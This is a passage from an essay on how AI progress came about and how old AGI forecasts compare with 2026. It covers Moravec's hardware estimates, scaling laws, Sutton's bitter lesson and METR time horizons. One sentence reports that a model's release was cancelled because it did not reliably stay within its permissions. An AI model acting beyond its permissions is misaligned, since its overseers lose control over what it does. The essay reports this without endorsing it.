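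A better test would give a network only what a child sees and hears. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came close to this by training a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with the words people spoke nearby. Tooby and Cosmides had argued that children can learn words only because they already share assumptions with adults, for example that "cup" means the whole cup and not its handle. The network had no such rule. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This skill is modest, limited to names for visible things and well short of what a two-year-old can do, but it suggests that some of the assumptions can be learned from ordinary experience.

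It is still unclear whether people inherit their grasp of objects or learn it in the first months of life. Engineers did not need the answer, because a network can learn enough about objects from data to solve these puzzles.

This limits what the prerequisites argument can take from evolutionary psychology. The field helped explain why the General Problem Solver was weak, but it supplied almost none of the parts of the systems that later worked. A forecaster who took it seriously in 2008 should have expected a longer wait, because it implied a long list of mechanisms and engineers had built very few of them. Hanson's old-timers counted missing innovations and Yudkowsky counted missing subsystems, but neither count included the possibility that a training procedure could produce many of the missing abilities together.

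## Computing power and data as an explanation of the stall

Training requires examples and a computer fast enough to use them. In the 1980s researchers had few examples and slow machines, which suggests a simpler explanation of the stall than the prerequisites argument. AI programs may have looked poor mainly because their computers were too small, regardless of what other sciences were discovering.

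The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case for this view in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), ten years before Schank and Yudkowsky's dispute. He reported that many veteran AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. After half a century of work, computers barely matched an insect. Moravec replied that they had only about as much computing power as an insect, so nobody should have expected more.

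### From the retina to the brain

Moravec measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He began with the retina, the part of the nervous system that he thought engineers could best compare with a program.

1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
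2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions per second, which is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the whole brain should therefore take about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each one, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, one-thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the estimate.

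### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec estimated that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Early AI laboratories had some of the largest machines of their day. As funding tightened and research groups multiplied, each group bought cheaper computers. The Vax of the early 1980s cost $100,000 and the Sun workstation that followed it cost $10,000, but both ran at about 1 MIPS.

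After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec pointed to programs from those years that read print, recognised speech and drove vehicles across country. He used chess programs as a comparison, because they had improved steadily during the decades when other AI programs were stuck. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity.

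Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that Moravec's paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales. But he noticed that its examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed to need knowledge, and a faster computer would not help them enter that knowledge.

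Hanson also asked whether it would be better to fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have powerful enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers with huge machines, on the same budget, would have them in year 14. He doubted that ten people could finish the necessary trial and error by then, so even he did not think hardware alone was enough.

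Other commentators questioned Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Anders Sandberg thought the retina was too specialised to represent the rest of the brain, and his rough count of signals between groups of nerve cells gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error changes the date when computers match the brain by less than seven years. Włodzisław Duch raised the more serious objection that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also promised enormous speed, in logical inferences per second, and had achieved little. Fast hardware may be necessary for intelligence, but a program also has to make good use of it.

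### Old networks with new ideas

One way to separate the effects of hardware from those of ideas is to give an old program modern methods but keep its size the same. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this with LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. The original data were lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same 16-by-16 pixels and used the same number of training images, 7,291. The original network took three days to train on a workstation, while his copy took 90 seconds on a laptop.

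| Version of the network | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 1989 result, on the original data | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| With a modern loss function and training rule | 7,291 | 72 |
| Also shifting the training images by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| Also using dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with more data and longer training | 50,000 | 54 |
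| All the modern methods and more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Together, the modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without any new data. They would have lengthened training on the 1989 workstation from three days to almost twelve. After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Many later inventions help only in much larger networks, and he concluded that further progress in 1989 would eventually have required a bigger computer.

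Slow computers also make it harder to find new ideas. A researcher whose network takes three days to train can try about 120 versions in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could train that many in three hours. Some of the 33 years of progress that he credited to ideas therefore depended partly on faster hardware. The experiment also doesn't show how much the same methods would have helped on a harder task, since every version of the network could only read digits.

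### New chess programs on old machines

The opposite test is to run a modern program on old hardware. Hippke did this for chess in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a program released in 2016, could examine. He played it against slower copies of itself and against older programs, then converted the results into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS. A desktop computer sold in 1994 could run at 70 MIPS, three years before IBM beat Kasparov with a supercomputer.

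This result weakens Moravec's chess check. If 68 MIPS is enough to play as well as Kasparov, the level of play is poor evidence of how much computing power a brain has. Deep Blue used tens of thousands of times more, by Moravec's count, because its programmers had worse methods. But programmers in 1994 could not simply have written Stockfish, because its developers tested small changes over enormous numbers of games, which took computing power that nobody had then. Hippke also gave the program a constant amount of memory, possibly more than a very old machine would have had.

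A year later, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke gave an old program more computing power and tested it only in fast games. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, but good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster in the eight years between the two versions. He estimated that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the improvement in play, depending on the rating list, and better programming explained the rest.

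Chess might be unusual, so other fields are a useful comparison. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, around half of them from hardware. Some planning programs had roughly doubled in speed each year even on the same computer.

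Grace warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly, and that easily measured abilities may improve faster than the ones we care about. Nearly all the clear figures come from closed tasks. For machine learning, she found that gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply, though progress on some vision tasks had recently been faster. AI Impacts later added a note that machine learning had sped up since she wrote. Even in 2013, then, a careful survey of past progress gave little sign of this speedup.

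### ImageNet, 2012

The turning point for faster progress in vision was the 2012 ImageNet contest. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes ImageNet as perhaps the best-known test in computer vision, with over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. A program could make five guesses about each picture and failed if none was right. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, failed on 15.3% of pictures. The runner-up, which relied on image features that engineers designed by hand, failed on 26.2%.

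The winning entry averaged the answers of several networks, some of which had trained on extra images. A single network failed on about 18% of images and would still have won easily. The table compares one such network with LeCun's. The count of multiplications is approximate and leaves out the backward pass.

| | LeCun's network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 times |
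| Numbers describing each image | 256 | about 150,000 | 590 times |
| Weights to learn | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,000 times |
| Multiplications in training | 10 billion | 75 million billion | 7 million times |
| Training time | 3 days, one workstation | 5 to 6 days, two graphics cards | |

Training AlexNet on the 1989 workstation would have taken more than 50,000 years. Its designers kept backpropagation and convolution, and added dropout, simpler units and altered copies of the training images, much as Karpathy did to the older network. Those ideas mattered, but no one could have tested them at AlexNet's size in 1989.

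The two largest changes came from outside AI and outside the three sciences in the prerequisites argument. Graphics cards became fast and cheap because people bought them to play video games. ImageNet's pictures came from the web, where millions of people had posted them for their own reasons, and paid workers then sorted them online. Psychology did make one contribution, since ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related concepts that the psychologist George Miller started in the 1980s.

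### How loss falls with computation

ImageNet showed that a large step up in size could help, but not how much the next step would bring. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, measured this for language models. They trained transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss, the average penalty for bad predictions, followed a simple rule:

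L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss and C is the computation used in training, provided that model size and data grow in step with it. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much, or roughly a million times.

A rule like this makes a stall easy to misread. It predicts no gain from hardware if researchers' computers stay the same for thirty years, and a gain small enough to look like a dead end if the computers become ten times faster. Researchers would notice how regular the improvement was only if they measured performance over a very wide range of sizes.

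Later work corrected Kaplan's group on how to use more computing power. The group had recommended using ten times the computation to train a model about five times as large on nearly twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow about equally, by roughly three times each. They trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests. Researchers have since traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group counted parameters in small models and set up their training.

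The simple formula also implies that the loss can fall to zero, which is impossible because text is never perfectly predictable. Later formulas add a constant for the loss that no model can remove. These formulas describe only the loss, so they don't predict when a model will be able to do a particular job.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) drew a general argument from this history. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the quickest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the specialised one. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning, and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

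Rodney Brooks replied the same year, arguing that people were still supplying knowledge. They had designed convolution, which builds in knowledge about images, and had labelled the training pictures. Sutton acknowledges part of this in his essay, writing that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances.

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, objected that Sutton had left out data. A Go program can generate as many examples as it needs by playing itself, but this is not possible for a program that diagnoses a rare disease. Where examples are scarce, built-in knowledge may be the only way to make up for the shortage. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks for which problems this stops being true.

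These replies limit the lesson but don't overturn it. Language models support the same point, because they get most of their knowledge from people. But that knowledge comes from text people had already written, so adding more of it takes much less work than adding assertions to Cyc. A forecaster needed only the narrower claim that learned knowledge would eventually overtake typed-in knowledge as computers grew more powerful, and Sutton's examples are convincing evidence for that claim.

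### How much came from better algorithms

Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed to train a specific capability. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation than it had in 2012, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. A 2024 analysis led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI found that the requirement for language models had halved faster, about every eight months.

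Language models are harder to compare over long periods, because tests soon become too easy to separate the best ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Their formula for the score of model m on test b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the formula can compare two models that never took the same one. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

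Ho and colleagues used this scale to estimate how quickly algorithms had become more efficient. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. One likely reason for the difference is that test scores reflect training done after a model has learned to predict text, such as practice at solving problems step by step. Estimates based only on text-prediction loss leave out this later training. The scale assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true.

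More fundamentally, estimates differ because the value of an idea can depend on the size of the computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with the older LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the largest scales of 2017, the estimated gap was about 77 times. Other improvements, such as a better training rule, helped about equally at every size.

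The transformer might have looked unimpressive if someone had invented it in 1989. In his experiment, Karpathy tried a miniature one about as large as LeCun's network, and it did worse than the convolutional design. When an idea helps only on large machines, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the idea and the machines. Algorithms will get a smaller share of the credit in an estimate made with small models than in one made with large models, and both estimates can be right.

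### Would faster computers have rescued symbolic AI?

More computing power helped symbolic programs on closed tasks. Deep Blue was largely a search program, and the logic solvers and planning programs in Grace's survey gained from hardware as well as from better methods. Cyc came close to testing whether more computing power would also help with general intelligence. Between 1984 and 2023, its staff went from machines of about 1 MIPS to computers at least 100,000 times faster, but Cyc's general theorem prover still ran out of time because of the combinatorial explosion.

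Hanson's objection to Moravec was correct for programs like Cyc, because faster machines did not help people type assertions faster. It did not hold for programs that learn from text, which can use more computing power to acquire more knowledge. Moravec had seen an early version of this in programs that read print. At 10 MIPS, they relied on features people had designed, and above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

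Search worked well once neural networks supplied the heuristics. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a trained network to pick out a few promising moves from the hundreds available, and then searched through their consequences. The founders of AI were right that search is a powerful method, but heuristics written by hand could not improve with more computing power.

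### What a forecaster could have known in 2008

Moravec's argument was easy to find in 2008. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power and the growth of hardware to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. Bostrom added a postscript in March 2008, two months before Yudkowsky's reply to Schank. Hanson had discussed the idea with Moravec. But accepting it meant disagreeing with most leading AI researchers. John McCarthy, for example, had not believed that AI needed more powerful computers, and Moravec said that generations of students had picked up this attitude.

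*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern 2026), a list of interview questions written partly by language models, asks what a reader at the time should have looked for before siding with Moravec. A reasonable answer is programs that improved with more computing power and data but no new hand-written knowledge. A few existed. In 2007, researchers at Google trained statistical language models for translation on up to two trillion words, and the translations kept improving as they added text. Peter Norvig, whom Hanson had counted among the old-timers, and two colleagues argued in a 2009 article that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

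Before 2010, nobody had shown that a network trained to predict text would also learn to answer questions and write programs. Nor could anyone have predicted the later growth in computation from the trend in chip prices. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 40 million times as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as was used to train AlexNet in 2012. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years, it would have grown by a factor of only about 45 over that period. Much of the remaining increase came from companies deciding to spend far more money once the networks had started to work.

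Even so, Moravec's account should have led people to give the early record less weight. Progress on 1 MIPS computers would look slow whether human-level AI was thirty years away or three hundred, so slow progress before 1990 is almost no evidence about which was true. The useful evidence comes mostly from 1990 to 2008, when researchers had faster machines and programs that learned from data were already improving.

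## How the old forecasts stand in 2026

Between 1998 and 2012, Moravec and several other people put dates on human-level AI, and some of those dates have now passed. Most of these forecasters also made a claim about how someone would build it. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguished timelines from "plans", their term for predictions that an approach will work if somebody carries it out. Checking the dates and the methods separately is useful because several forecasters did much better on one than on the other.

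### The dates

In 1998, Moravec predicted that "the required hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s", by which he meant about 100 trillion operations a second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) restated the goal as a $1,000 personal computer with that power by about 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale for $2,000 in January 2025, does roughly 100 trillion calculations a second. The forecast was very close, though the comparison is loose because Moravec counted a different kind of instruction.

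His earlier targets are a warning, though. In 1974 he thought a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could get there in about ten years by connecting a million chips. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10 trillion. In 2004 Virginia Tech passed that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars. Moravec noted that such machines were not available for robotics, but the hardware he had once thought sufficient did not lead to human-level AI.

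One reason Moravec's forecast missed is that training a network takes far more computation than running it. Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec* suggests that Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long AI forecast for Open Philanthropy in 2020, would explain the miss this way. On Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, a machine running at 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to train it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) raised the more basic objection that nobody had shown that an AI needs the same processing power as a brain. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

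Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, also extrapolated from hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would pass the Turing test by 2029 and set the date for the Singularity at 2045. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Since 2002, Kurzweil has had a bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that require hours of conversation.

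Machines have already passed short versions of the Turing test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute tests took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine passing the test were 2020, 2040 and 2075, so the 2025 result is early by their standards. They also thought that $100 billion in funding would change the dates by only a few years. A typo gave some of them the figure of $1 billion, but these specialists still seem to have underrated how much funding would help.

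Shane Legg's forecast is the most precise of the group. In his December 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg said he had spent ten years predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025" (quoted on a mailing list by Fernhout, 2009). The post put his average date at 2028, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he told an interviewer that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His middle estimate had hardly moved, but the late end of his range was much later.

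Shane Legg said in December 2025 that "minimal AGI" was one to five years away, probably about two, according to Frontier Voices' page *Shane Legg*. The page describes this as sixteen years of consistency. But Legg defines minimal AGI as an AI that no longer fails at mental tasks in ways that would surprise you in a person, and he distinguishes it from full AGI, which could also match a genius who invents new physics. It is unclear whether "roughly human level" meant the easier target in 2009. By his own account, 2025 was too early for either. He had added that "sceptics will deny that it's happened when it does", which is probably true, but sceptics would also deny it if AGI had not happened.

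Legg also made a shorter-term forecast, which is easier to check. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, about two and a half years after that deadline. It was a single network that played video games, described pictures, held simple conversations and controlled a robot arm, but it could not hear.

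Schank wrote in 2008 that human-like AI would not come in his lifetime "nor in my grandson's lifetime". He died in January 2023, so he was right about his own lifetime on almost any definition of human-like AI. The claim about his grandson may not be settled until near the end of the century. Schank was no more hopeful in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), where he wrote that machines "are not going to think any time soon".

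Yudkowsky's early forecasts were wrong. In 1999 he called 2020 the "most realistic estimate" for an AI that improves itself past human level. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 2001 forecast for the AI of Yudkowsky's own team: "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky gave no year in his reply to Schank, and he later said that naming years was harmful to clear thinking. He has not avoided it completely, since in 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

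| Forecast | What was to happen | When | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware to match a brain in cheap machines | 2020s | Roughly met |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | AI that improves itself past human level | 2020 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky's team, 2001 | Its own AI passes human level | 2005 to 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes a long Turing test | 2029 | Open, short tests passed |
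| Schank, 2008 | Machines as smart as people | After his grandson's lifetime | Open |
| Legg, 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, range to 2036 | 2025 missed, range open |
| Legg, 2011 | "Proto-AGI" | By the end of 2019 | Roughly met in 2022 |
| Hanson, 2012 | Human-level AI at the current pace | At least a century | Open |

### What AI can do now

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave at least 16 hours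 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the rise from minutes to hours.

The companies also measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security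 reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Outside tests are less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had written the papers rejected both sets of results. Reliability is another weakness. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions.

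People disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. One reader commenting on an essay by Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, dates AGI to 2022 and thinks people have since been predicting something far above human level. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, is AGI. There is evidence for both views, because models that write most of a company's code still can't run a research project unsupervised.

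### How far away was it in 2008?

Nobody can measure how wrong the veterans were until human-level AI exists, but each current forecast implies an answer. The table uses the date by which each group gives human-level AI about a 50% chance, except for the company leaders, who just say when they expect AGI. The last column gives the share of the time between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and the forecast date that had passed by 2008.

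| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Years from 2008 | Wait already over in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, early 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | 2027 to 2030 | 19 to 22 | 70% or more |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general system, including robotic skills | 2032 | 24 | 68% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better or more cheaply than people | 2047 | 39 | 57% |
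| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 | 42 | 55% |
| Hanson, early 2020s | AI that matches most people in every intellectual domain | 2150 | 142 | 27% |

The first and third rows come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The review finds none of these groups especially reliable. Company leaders see the next models before anyone else, but they also have products to sell. The researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could by 2024 at the latest. In 2023, researchers' median date for machines that can do every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Yet when asked about automating every occupation, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance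 by 2047 for every task.

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. In 2020, their median forecast was that AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before, and in July the site's question list showed October 2032. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus's definition of AGI is too strict because it requires general robotic ability, but also too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

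In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. People often leave out this condition, which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. A single forecaster who gave both answers would be giving AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The institute has also said that, judging by recent test results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

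The forecast for 2150 comes from Hanson's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* The piece is undated but mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the systems in the news, so the forecast may not be his view in 2026. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come in the next thirty years and offered to bet on it. As a student in 1983, he had read about impressive AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon surpass people and left for Silicon Valley. He says that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far AI still has to go.

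Hanson's positive argument is that people earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of income was high, but that share had always been very low and was rising very slowly.

This is a better measure than asking researchers for a percentage, because anyone can look it up. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Together that is less than 0.1 per cent of world output, so the share remains very low, but it is no longer rising slowly as it was when Hanson wrote. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points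 out that Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, but grants that projecting such a rate forward would be stupid. Nine doublings would take the two companies' revenue to nearly half of world output. Hanson's measure therefore gives a very late date if the share grows by a steady amount each year and a fairly early one if it keeps doubling, a weakness it shares with his survey of researchers.

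If Hanson is right about 2150, the veterans were right too. Under the other forecasts, more than half of the wait for human-level AI was over by 2008, and Schank's estimate of two lifetimes was too long.

### Who was right about method?

Moravec's forecasts have held up well. In "Power and Presence", a chapter of his 1998 book, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". In the exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), he said that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious and that a machine would need trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge to match it, which is a fair description of a language model. He also expected robots to retrace the evolution of the brain from the bottom up, but machines learned to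 write essays before they could reliably tidy a kitchen.

Schank's alternative to human-like AI was a set of specialised intelligences that would "make lousy companions". Companies instead built general systems that can discuss shipping accidents, sales and foreign policy, and many people treat them as companions. In 2011, Legg thought AGI would be getting close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games in 2020, but it learned each game separately, and the broadest abilities came from training on text.

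Garfinkel has written the most detailed criticism of Yudkowsky's record. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team finds some deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. He argued that a little code and a modest computer would be enough, because a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, the brain's design does not look very complicated compared with an operating system, and a small change in architecture seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data.

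Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side of the debate fits the following decade better than Yudkowsky's, though neither man was imagining deep learning. Hanson had praised Cyc during the debate, and he later thought copied human brains were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. Neither has reached it yet. The essay *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* also argues for steady change driven by computing power over Yudkowsky's sudden explosion, but part of its case rests on a doubtful argument about quantum computers that a commenter rebutted.

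Yudkowsky's defenders object that the clearest failures date from his youth, and that he has asked readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person. Garfinkel answers that old forecasts are easier to judge than recent ones, and he also gives later examples. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still describing a theory of AI, a successor to his five levels, that might let a handful of brilliant people build AI. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked unfavourable cases, and later wrote that he should have either dropped or better defended his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. The selection matters more for deciding whom to trust than for the narrower question of whether AI would advance mainly through insight or computing power. On that question, Yudkowsky's expectation was wrong about the systems that exist today.

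Yudkowsky now says much the same about the field as a whole. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that AI has advanced because engineers learned to "grow" AIs, while research aimed at understanding intelligence ran into "years of dead ends and stagnation". This is a large concession to the veterans, because the approach he favoured in 2008 stalled.

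Yudkowsky and Soares still think that people can understand intelligence in principle. They repeat Yudkowsky's 2008 argument from human evolution, and add that science has good answers to questions that once seemed hopelessly philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. Engineers also understand how Deep Blue works, because people wrote every part of it. These are good reasons to expect a science of intelligence one day, but Yudkowsky and Soares write on the same page that humanity is nowhere near one.

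According to the prerequisites argument, the sciences would work out the parts of a mind, and then someone would put them together. Engineers instead trained very large networks, and they can't yet explain most of what those networks learned. The argument was right that programs could be poor even when much better ones were close, but its list of prerequisites mostly left out what led to the better ones.

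In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, went to a conference and wrote that worries about AI were distracting a charitable movement. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, written eleven years later, he calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong. He had assumed that if AI mattered, computer scientists, insurers and banks would be preparing for it, and he now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he believed. He credits the people he met with being open to the possibility that AI mattered, not with having the right theory. That credit should be discounted somewhat, because the attendees he remembers are the ones who became prominent. They also had evidence that nobody had in 2008, since AlexNet had come out three years before the conference.

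### Do today's sceptics repeat the veterans' inference?

Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading network of 1989, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). One of his arguments compares their training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes, some fifty times the text used to train a large language model in 2024. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn how the world works from something like video. But most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, so the byte count exaggerates how much the child learns from it, and people blind from birth are no less intelligent.

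His predictions about what models can learn from text have a poor record. In a 2022 interview, he said a model trained on text would never learn, for example, that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he thought nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, language models were answering questions of this kind correctly.

LeCun has also argued that small errors pile up over a long answer, as they did in Cyc's long chains of reasoning. Models can now check their work and go back to fix mistakes, which is why METR's time horizons could grow. But the argument still applies when a job demands high reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks will complete 99% of tasks only if they take about ten minutes or less.

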